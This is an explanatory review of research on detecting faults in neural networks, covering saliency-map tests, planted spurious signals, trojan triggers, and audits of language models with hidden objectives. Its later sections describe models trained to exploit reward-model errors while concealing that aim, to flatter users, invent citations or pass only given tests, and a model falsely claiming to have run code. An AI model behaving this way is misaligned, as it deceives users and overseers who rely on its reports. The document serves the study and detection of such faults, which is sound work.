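To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers gave small pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things and compared the resulting maps with those from a network trained on clothing. The maps from a network trained on ImageNet looked moderately similar to the clothing network's, with a similarity of 0.57 for gradients and 0.67 for integrated gradients. But the two networks' rankings of pixels by importance had a correlation of about zero. Both maps presumably traced the outline of the garment, which is all a person would notice.

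### Why some heat maps ignore the upper layers

The researchers planted a fault in the parameters of VGG-16, an older network trained on ImageNet, by resetting its layers to random values one after another, starting at the top. The top layers turn the network's features into an answer, so a faithful heat map should change when those layers are reset. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet, DeepTaylor, PatternNet, Pattern Attribution and one version of LRP hardly changed.

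These methods work backwards through the network, as a gradient calculation does, but modify the calculation so that positive contributions dominate. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf to explain the failure. Each step backwards multiplies the scores by a matrix. If the matrices contain no negative numbers, the product of many of them approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

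Suppose each step multiplies the scores by a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Starting scores of (1, 0) become (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13). Starting scores of (0, 1) become (1, 2), then (4, 5), then (13, 14). After three steps, two different starting points have produced nearly the same pattern. The top layers determine the starting scores, so in a deep network they affect little except the brightness of the map.

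The test is a useful warning that some heat maps can look sensible for a network that no longer works. Gradients, integrated gradients and a version of LRP equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input did better on the test. An engineer doesn't need a heat map to notice that a network has lost its top layers, because its accuracy collapses.

### What 54 testers relied on

The researchers also recruited 54 people through a university mailing list and asked them to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. More than 80 percent said they had experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs, the breeds each model predicted, and heat maps. They then rated whether each model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

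The testers firmly rejected a network trained on random labels, one with a reset top layer, and one that had to classify breeds it had never seen. They did so mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The errors were easy to see, especially in the network trained on random labels, because the researchers had scrambled all of its labels, not just 10 percent.

Testers found it harder to detect the fault in a network that relied on backgrounds. Each breed had its own scenery in both the training and test pictures, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs, so testers could no longer detect the fault from wrong predictions. The median rating was 2 with gradient maps and SmoothGrad (a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the picture), and 3 with integrated gradients. Some testers still recommended the model, although most said that the maps had not highlighted what they expected.

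The mean ratings suggest that two of the methods helped more than the study's conclusion implies. With gradient maps, the mean fell from 3.88 for the normal model to 2.35 for the one that relied on backgrounds, and with SmoothGrad it fell from 3.77 to 1.98. With integrated gradients, it rose from 2.81 to 3.05, so people who saw those maps doubted the normal model as much as the faulty one. The strange scenery may also have made testers suspicious, and the study had no group without heat maps to check this. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may rely on predictions less when they can't judge the answer.

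### Tag, stripes and blur

In the 2020 tests, the experimenters knew what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when an engineer doesn't. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag.

They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In one class of each collection, they planted a signal, which was either a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. The networks sorted the hand X-rays into five age groups, and the class with the signal was "pre-puberty".

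To check that a network relied on the signal, they defined a spurious score. For a signal planted in class j, it is

SC = P( f(x with the signal) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

where f(x) is the class that the network chooses for picture x. Suppose a network puts 200 untagged hands into other age groups, and 180 of them move to "pre-puberty" after someone pastes the tag onto them. The score is then 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

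They then used SSIM again to compare heat maps in three ways. The known-signal measure compares the spurious network's map for a picture containing the signal with a mask of the signal alone, so a high value is good. The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious and normal networks' maps for the same picture without the signal. A high value is bad, because the spurious network's map would not look unusual. The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison for a picture that contains the signal. A high value is again bad, because the normal network would seem to rely on the signal. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

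| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

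The researchers treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. In the gradient row, the 0.65 means the spurious network's maps moderately resembled the mask of the tag, so an engineer looking for a tag would probably see it. The 0.37 means the two networks' maps for untagged hands were only weakly similar, and the 0.51 means their maps for tagged hands were moderately similar. For the blur, the known-signal value falls to 0.21, so even someone who knew about the blur would have had trouble seeing it in the map.

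Guided Backpropagation was best at highlighting a known tag, but it also had the highest values for concern and false alarms. This fits the earlier result with the reset layers, since the method's maps depend more on the picture than on what the network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. These values alone don't establish this, because 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity on their scale, so most methods gave noticeably different maps for the two networks. But the engineer has only one network and can't make this comparison. Even if she also had a normal one, she would need to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ, which the study does not report.

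Another comparison casts doubt on heat maps even when the signal is known. The researchers compared the normal network's heat map for a picture with a tag to a mask of the tag. For the dog photographs, the similarity (SSIM) between the gradient map and the mask was 0.76 for the normal network and 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag. SSIM may account for part of this similarity, since a mask of a small tag is dark almost everywhere and so are many heat maps. Still, a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the network depended on it, whereas pasting the tag onto new pictures clearly distinguished the two networks.

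### Concept activation vectors and training examples

The study also tested concept activation vectors, which measure how far a prediction depends on a concept that a person supplies. An engineer collects pictures with the concept and pictures without it, and records one layer's activations for each. She trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector v is at right angles to the boundary between them and points towards the pictures with the concept. The sensitivity of a prediction to the concept is

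S = ∇f(a) · v

where ∇f(a) is the gradient of the class's output with respect to the activations a. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient is (1, 0.5), S is 1.0, so moving the activations slightly towards "tag" raises the output. If the gradient is (0.8, −0.6), S is 0 and the same movement has no immediate effect. TCAV, the method in the study, uses these sensitivities to score a whole class.

Delzer and Bender point out that both sets of pictures should usually come from the same class, or the vector will also capture whatever else distinguishes the classes. They also describe an alternative that is less sensitive to noise, which is to divide the covariance between the activations and the concept labels by the variance of the labels. If each picture either has the concept or lacks it, the result is the difference between the average activations of the two sets.

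For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the finger joints, wrists and other regions that doctors use to judge age, and the researchers tested these as concepts along with the planted signals. When they tested for the tag or the stripes, TCAV distinguished the spurious networks from the normal ones. It did poorly with the blur, but it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the researchers tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between the networks, so an engineer who doesn't think to test for a tag could wrongly conclude that the network is sound. The researchers also tried a program that finds its own concepts by cutting pictures into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and failed with the stripes and the blur.

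Training-data attribution depended on the same kind of prior knowledge. When the researchers started from an X-ray with the planted signal, more training pictures with that signal appeared at the top of a spurious network's ranking, but someone has to choose such an X-ray first. The fault also improved a common measure of quality, the share of top-ranked pictures in the test picture's class, so the spurious network could look more trustworthy than the normal one.

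### The blinded study

The researchers recruited 200 people for the second user study and warned only some of them that a model might rely on spurious signals. Those who weren't warned were called "blinded". Participants again rated models from 1 to 5, with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or no explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
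|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without an explanation, participants gave the spurious model a 4 whether or not they had been warned, so the warning alone did not help. Among the blinded participants, each kind of explanation lowered the spurious model's rating to 3, a statistically significant drop. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw training examples also gave the normal model a 3. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the spurious model. A TCAV chart names the tag as a concept, whereas a person looking at a heat map has to notice the tag and decide that it shouldn't matter. Even people who notice it may not object, since participants in *When more precision is worse* (2026) seemed to encourage shortcut learning.

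### Confirming a suspected fault and discovering an unsuspected one

The tools were better at confirming a fault that someone already suspected than at revealing one nobody had thought of. In his thesis, Adebayo describes two options for an engineer who has no particular signal in mind. She can list possible signals and test for each, which works only if the real one is on her list and her method doesn't raise false alarms. Or she can check explanations of ordinary pictures for anything that looks wrong, which works only if a faulty model's explanations look odd even when the pictures don't contain the signal.

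Once she suspects a tag, she can test for it directly, as the researchers did to estimate the spurious score. The practical value of explanations therefore depends mostly on whether they help her discover tags she doesn't already suspect, and the evidence for that is weaker.

The 2022 measures may make discovery look harder than it often is. The cause-for-concern measure assumes that none of the pictures the engineer inspects contains the signal, but her held-out pictures usually come from the same source as the training data, so some may contain it. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the source tag because some of the horse pictures they made heat maps for had one. If a visible signal appears in the pictures the engineer inspects, gradient maps will often highlight it. She would probably still miss a signal like the blur, or a very rare tag.

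### How far the results reach

The planted signals were unusually clean because experimenters pasted them in, and the thresholds of 0.85 and 0.1 excluded networks that relied on a signal only part of the time, as many real ones probably do. The networks were also small or old, and the explanation methods in the 2022 study date from 2018 or earlier. Of the 200 participants, 99 had limited or no familiarity with machine learning, and only 51 were researchers or practitioners. The study is therefore weak evidence of what a specialist could find in a week spent on one model.

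Direct replications seem to be rare, but newer experiments with planted signals remove some of these limits. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), mainly a study of repair, planted shortcuts of three strengths and tested both a convolutional network and a transformer, a newer kind of network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to different shares of the training pictures in one class. As the share grew, more of the most important pixels fell inside the patch. This is encouraging for methods that confirm a fault, since the study explained pictures known to contain the patch.

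*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a test more relevant to discovering faults. The researchers planted a shortcut at four rates and measured how much importance their method gave to the real concepts in the pictures. That importance fell as the network's accuracy on clean pictures fell, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two collections. A drop in the importance of real concepts could therefore be a sign of a fault, even if nobody has identified the shortcut. But an engineer with one finished network has no series of networks to compare it with, so she would need some idea of how much importance the real concepts should have.

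Other researchers try to replace the person who inspects heat maps one by one. The method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance across a whole dataset, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of different models. This pooling works best if the signal stays in the same place across pictures. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that it does. For signals without a clear location, Delzer and Bender suggest grouping attributions from deeper layers, where features that overlap in the picture, such as a texture and a colour cast, may be easier to separate.

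*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which need no list of concepts, to recover known parts of scenes and animals from a network without labels for those parts. *BlueGlass* (2025) used one to examine an object detector and found a latent for hands that seemed to contribute to predictions of knives and phones even when there were none in the picture. Similarly, *UNBOX* (2026) used a black-box method and found that a classifier recognised a "space bar" in any typing scene, whether or not the key was visible. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reports automatically discovering spurious signals in a vision transformer, with freight cars and hummingbirds as examples.

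These findings concern unplanned faults in real networks, so nobody knows how many faults the methods missed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge, and notes that sparse autoencoders often find nothing useful on data unlike the training data.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a procedure for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. A program proposes patterns that might be shortcuts, checks each against every training example, and keeps those that predict the label in two separate parts of the data. A separate step then tests whether the classifier relies on them. With a final test like this, the proposals don't have to be reliable, as long as they include the real shortcut.

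## Tests on models with hidden triggers and hidden behaviours

In the experiments with planted tags and blurs, an engineer could come across a picture containing the signal. But some faults depend on something that none of her pictures contain. Suppose a photo tagger labels a picture of a wallet "orangutan" whenever there is a green star on it, and she has no such pictures. This fault is called a trojan if someone planted it on purpose, so that a chosen trigger in the input forces a chosen output.

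A trojan does little harm to a photo app as long as nobody shows the app the trigger, because average performance stays the same. But anyone who knows the trigger can cause the error at will. A setting where accidental errors do little harm may therefore not be low-stakes when the model has a trojan, for example if a marketplace uses the same network to screen out forbidden goods.

### Searching for an input that provokes the fault

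Input attribution divides the output for one picture among the parts of that picture. A star that isn't in the picture can't receive a score, so heat maps for a thousand ordinary wallets may all look normal. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP make won't contain a star either, unless one is already in the data. Training-data attribution starts from a wrong answer, and the engineer has not seen one.

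Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that tools tied to a dataset can only describe how a model responds to features in that dataset, and that an engineer who has the data may learn as much by looking at the model's answers. They therefore tested feature synthesis, a kind of input synthesis in which a program builds a feature from scratch to cause a chosen output.

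One version searches for an adversarial patch, a small image that makes the network choose class c wherever someone pastes it. The program starts with random pixels and adjusts the patch P to minimise

average over x and t of [ −log p_c(x with t(P) pasted in) ] + λ × V(P)

Here x is a randomly chosen picture, t is a random change of position, angle or size, and p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. V(P) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term penalises noisy patches, and λ sets its weight. Suppose λ is 0.01. If a noisy patch with V = 60 makes the network give "orangutan" a probability of 0.9 on every picture, it scores 0.11 + 0.60 = 0.71. A smooth green star with V = 20 and a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42, so the program chooses the star because its score is lower.

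The program uses the network's gradients to find a good direction for each adjustment, so it can succeed where random guessing would not. But a patch that makes the network output "orangutan" need not resemble the trigger. A picture of an orangutan would work just as well, and a texture that means nothing to a person might too.

Other methods restrict the search to make the results easier to recognise. Robust feature-level adversaries adjust the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels, so the patch tends to look like an object. Casper and colleagues' method, SNAFUE, starts from such patches and looks for photographs that produce similar activations in the network. It then pastes these photographs into other pictures and keeps the photographs that most often fool the network.

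### Twelve trojans and a thousand participants

Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a network trained on ImageNet. Four used a patch as the trigger, such as the green star or a smiley face. Four used a style, such as elephant-skin texture spread over the whole picture. The other four used an ordinary object. A fork in a photograph, for example, was meant to make the network label it "cicada". The patches and styles worked in 82 to 100 percent of test pictures, but the objects worked in only 31 to 43 percent. The network's accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

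The researchers first ran 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a patch trigger, an advantage that an engineer would not have. They measured how well each heat map matched the position of the patch. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture without using the network.

They then tested nine synthesis methods, seven from earlier work and two of their own, without giving the methods any pictures of the triggers. Each method produced 100 images for each trojan, and the researchers kept the 10 that best met the method's objective. They showed each method's images to a separate group of 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. A tenth group of 100 saw images from all nine methods, bringing the total to 1,000 people.

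Random guessing would get 12.5 percent of answers right, and the best result was 49 percent. That result implies that about 42 percent of people recognised the trigger, if the rest guessed at random. Robust feature-level adversaries and SNAFUE were the best single methods. Showing people images from all nine methods worked slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method helped people identify the styles. Images made to activate internal neurons were less useful than images made to activate the output for the target class.

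The multiple-choice format makes the task easier than real debugging. The program was given the output that the trojan forced, and the participants knew that one of eight options was right. An engineer who suspects a trojan in a network with 1,000 classes might have to look through 10 images for each class, or 10,000 in all, and she would have no list of possible triggers.

A 2024 competition made part of the task more realistic. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes it and also gives the 49 percent figure for the earlier benchmark. Entrants tried to beat that figure and to name the secret triggers of four further trojans. They still knew the output each trojan forced, but had no list of possible triggers to choose from.

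A team led by Jieun Yun set the new record with a modified image generator. They penalised patches that resembled the target class and compared the faulty network's predictions with those of a clean one. Yun's team and another entrant, Angus Nicolson, also named all four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). The five entries together made 15 correct guesses out of 20.

Nicolson used CLIP to turn words into concept vectors for the faulty network, without synthesising images. He then ranked the words by how much more sensitive the faulty network was to them than a clean network was. This comparison is a good way to discard features that belong to the class anyway, but an engineer who has downloaded a network may not have a clean version to compare it with.

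By the end of the competition, at least one method had worked for each patch and each object, but none had worked for any of the styles. Like the blur in the 2022 experiments, a style has no specific location in a picture.

### An auditing game with a language model

A hidden fault in a language model can be more general than a trigger with a fixed answer. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model deliberately trained to do whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models, the networks that grade answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. The model exploited these errors, including some it had not been trained to exploit, and did not disclose its objective when asked.

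Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. After an open-ended investigation, they received one example of the bad behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Their access to the model varied, but the important difference was their access to the training data. Three teams could search a sample of it, and all three found the objective and the 52 errors. The fourth team had no training data and failed.

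The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the active latents of a sparse autoencoder, and found one that was also active on training documents about errors in reward models. The researchers first thought they had extracted hidden knowledge from the model. They then entered the same sentence into a search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, which found the documents equally well without using the model.

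The autoencoder did better than a search when researchers started from one of the model's answers. A search based on an omelette recipe with chocolate in it returned only other recipes. But the autoencoder's latents for errors in reward models were active while the model was writing the recipe, and turning them on and off changed whether it added chocolate. Anthropic still concludes that the work does not establish whether such tools are valuable for audits in practice.

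The game is good evidence that access to training data can matter more than the choice of tool, but with only one team in the comparison, it doesn't show how much more. Its solution was also unusually convenient because a small set of documents explained everything that was wrong, whereas no such set explained the weakened refusals in OLMo 2.

### AuditBench and the gap between evidence and answers

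People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. To compare tools on many models, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used a language model as the investigator in *AuditBench* (2026). They built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included flattering the user, inventing citations, and favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. They planted the behaviour in half of the models with example conversations, and in the other half with documents describing it.

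The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It worked until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with every tool, or 896 times per tool. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Investigator's tool | Success rate (percent) |
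|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Fixing the start of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

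The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, for example, the model continues raw text outside the chat format and may produce something that resembles its training data. Text completion alone did not improve on chat, but it became useful when a helper model wrote many different prompts for it and returned all the results.

The tools that read or changed activations sometimes helped. On the group of models that was easiest to audit, the five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on average in any group, but they helped in particular cases. For one version of a model biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 using an autoencoder,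 and 15 using text completion with a helper.

Sheshadri and colleagues emphasise a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool can produce the right evidence without leading the investigator to the right answer. Sometimes the investigator did not use the tool. It never called plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. In other runs, it had the evidence but did not understand it. One model, for example, cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles.

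Extra evidence can also distract an investigator. With chat alone, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. With the Petri summaries as well, it found this behaviour in only 37, because it relied on the summaries and asked the model fewer questions of its own. The summaries did help with models that deferred to users who were wrong, raising the number of successes from 17 to 41. Steering towards honesty made some models report faults they did not have, and the investigator followed up on these false reports.

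A developer who tests a tool by checking whether its output contains a clue will therefore overestimate how much it helps. The size of the overestimate depends on the investigator, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents may need less help. But a better investigator would also get more out of chat, so the other tools might not become more worthwhile.

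### Finding flaws through queries alone

Black-box tests did well in AuditBench, although researchers often justify explanation tools by pointing to faults that such tests miss. A blinded experiment from November 2026, reported in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used only queries. Liu and Yang trained eight models, ranging from logistic regression to neural networks, on records from the International Stroke Trial. The models used 25 facts about a patient to predict either death or the combined outcome of death or dependency within six months.

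Liu and Yang made three faulty copies of each model by adding a function δ to its output:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

The output is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the outcome to the probability of its absence. In one copy, δ was −1 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as being over 75 with a particular symptom, and 0 for everyone else. If the true model gave a patient in that group a probability of 50 percent, the faulty copy gave about 27 percent. In the second copy, δ reversed the effect of an established risk factor. In the third, it added a step of one unit at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

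GPT-6 Astra audited 32 models three times each without being told which were faulty. It could write code to get a model's predictions, but had no access to the model's parameters or the patients' records. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on faulty models, or 96 percent. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95 percent confidence interval is 80 to 99 percent. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

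Liu and Yang wrote a program to find the flaws, and it found all 24. The comparison favours the program because they knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the language model's instructions named the same three kinds of flaw, so the experiment does not show how well either would find a kind that was not specified in advance.

The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 percent failed the check. Most of the failures were real but small steps in the model's output, but 15 percent of the 1,089 reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. The order of the list helped with the faulty models, because the auditor listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69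 runs that found it. The order helped much less with the clean models, where the first problem passed the check in only 6 runs.

An engineer can easily deal with false alarms like these by checking each one with more queries. An explanation tool for such a model would be useful only if it found flaws that queries miss, or found the same flaws with less work. For two neural networks, Liu and Yang also tested whether access to the parameters helped the auditor describe the model. The description accounted for 95.1 percent of the variation in the model's output with access and 94.7 percent without it.

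Queries are especially effective here because the models have few inputs. With 25 inputs, a program can test all 300 pairs and 2,300 triples. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels, the size Casper and colleagues used for their patch triggers, has 12,288 colour values, and no program could try all the combinations. Gradients make the search practical, so access to the network's parameters is more clearly useful for finding a trigger in a picture than for finding a flaw in a table of clinical data.

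### Scoring explanations by what they predict

The previous tests all used planted faults, but in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested explanation tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They couldn't know its true cause for certain, so they asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes.

One of their examples is a mistake by Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. When prompted to explain a script, it generated an explanation in which the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The function's two inputs are named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

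An automated procedure collected such cases from real conversations. A language model looked for unexpected behaviour, proposed causes and tested them by editing the prompt and sampling new answers. Each edit was turned into a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers kept only claims where the measured change was at least 50 points (labelled true) or at most 15 points (labelled false).

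Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It read the conversation and could sometimes also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (which describes activations in words), or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). On 1,294 claims, it reached an AUC of 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The tools also gave no improvement with two other predictor models or with a second target model. The AUC of one predictor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural language autoencoder.

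The tools did change the predictions, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma gave a wrong explanation of a code fragment, and the activation descriptions repeated the same memorised phrase at every position. The predictor correctly concluded that removing the surrounding code would make no difference. In another case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel the user had not named. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor decided Gemma had chosen a well-known name. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, and the predictor had noticed this when it did not have the descriptions.

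The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link in only 0.6 percent of the claims where the feature did cause the behaviour. The predictor had to infer the other causal links, as an engineer does from a heat map.

Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much such tools help with proposing causes. They revisited the case of the Claude version that answered English prompts in Russian, where activation descriptions had led researchers to badly translated training examples. They described only the behaviour to two Claude models whose training had ended before the case became public, and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 gave the reported cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. An engineer could have used such a guess to start searching the training data.

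The experiment leaves out tools that intervene in the network, such as steering, because an intervention is close to running the test itself. It also covers only behaviour that a clear edit to the prompt can change. An engineer who has the model would make that edit instead of using the tools, and a full investigation of one behaviour cost about one or two dollars. The result matters most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. The tools might do better on those questions, but nobody can check their answers, and their failure on the cases that can be checked is a reason to doubt them.

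### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Tests with planted faults are useful only if their results carry over to accidental faults. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly, so finding one may be much easier than ordinary debugging. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training on a secret word or a strange opinion can also leave traces of it in the activations even when the prompt is about something else, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. Gemma's mistake about the random numbers came from two words already in the prompt, so nothing in the activations looked out of place.

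In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method used to plant a quirk in a model affects how easily tools find it. They trained 61 small language models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found the same quirk should then come mainly from the training method.

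How often activation oracles identified the quirk varied widely with the training method. The average was 41.1 percent, but the rate was 16.3 percent for models that had learned the quirk from another faulty model's answers, and 10.8 percent when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how an accidental fault might arise. Changing the source of the training examples also affected the results, and the training method that made quirks easiest to find differed from one quirk to another. The models were small and the quirks simple, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

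In AuditBench, too, success rates vary between groups of models, averaging 51.3 percent on the easiest group and 22.2 percent on the hardest. A success rate therefore depends on both the tool and how the faults were planted. The 58 percent for text completion and the 96 percent in the clinical test don't show what share of natural faults an audit would find.

Defenders of these tests can reply that planted faults are probably easier to find, so a tool that misses them is unlikely to do better on natural ones. This is a fair argument against relying on a tool that fails, and it explains why an engineer can learn more from the failures in these experiments than from the successes. But it depends on the two kinds of fault differing only in difficulty. A heat map that cannot locate a pasted smiley face might still be useful for another kind of fault, and Casper and colleagues doubt that failure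 on their benchmark is strong evidence against a tool.

A better reply is to try a method on planted faults first and then on natural ones. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with a test based on how easily a model learns. They train it briefly on examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small fraction p of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more readily. Their measure is

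R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all of them)

where the score is how strongly the model then shows the behaviour.

The test distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on. It also worked on a fault that nobody had planted: the open model Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. With 5 percent of the parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the model was not known to do.

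This is encouraging evidence that a method developed on planted faults can also work on faults that weren't planted, although the method doesn't explain the model's behaviour or find the prompt that triggers it. The engineer also has to suspect the behaviour before she can collect examples of it. Other researchers had already used a large black-box search to find prompts that made Qwen3.6 invent results, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their test with such methods in a realistic audit.

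## What people do with explanations in experiments and at work

An explanation that contains the right clue is still useless if the reader overlooks or misunderstands that clue. The best-known experiment, which used pictures of wolves and huskies, suggests that people usually notice the clue. They did much worse in later experiments with less obvious faults.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

LIME's developers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies for the 2016 paper that introduced their method, because they wanted to know whether people would notice the fault. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. People often retell the story as an accident, in which the researchers were surprised to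 find that their classifier had learned to detect snow.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier was right about eight photographs and wrong about two, one of a wolf without snow and one of a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw LIME explanations for the same photographs and answered the same questions again.

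Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

The explanations probably caused most of this change. But no group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some students may have thought of the snow just because they looked again. The fault was also easy to find, since both mistakes pointed to it and 12 students had suspected it without help. An engineer at work may have hundreds of mistakes with several causes.

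The same paper describes an experiment with spurious signals that occurred naturally in the data. The researchers trained two classifiers to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in an old collection of internet discussions. Some of the most informative words in these posts come from headers and authors' names, which don't help classify other texts. For one classifier, the researchers removed many of these words by hand. On held-out posts, the original classifier scored 94.0 percent and the cleaned one 88.6 percent. On 1,638 web pages about the same subjects, the original scored 57.3 percent and the cleaned one 69.0 percent, so an engineer who relied on the held-out score would have picked the worse classifier.

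The researchers recruited 100 people without machine-learning expertise through Amazon Mechanical Turk for each version of the experiment. Participants compared the two classifiers' explanations for up to six posts, with up to six words highlighted in each, and were good at picking the better classifier.

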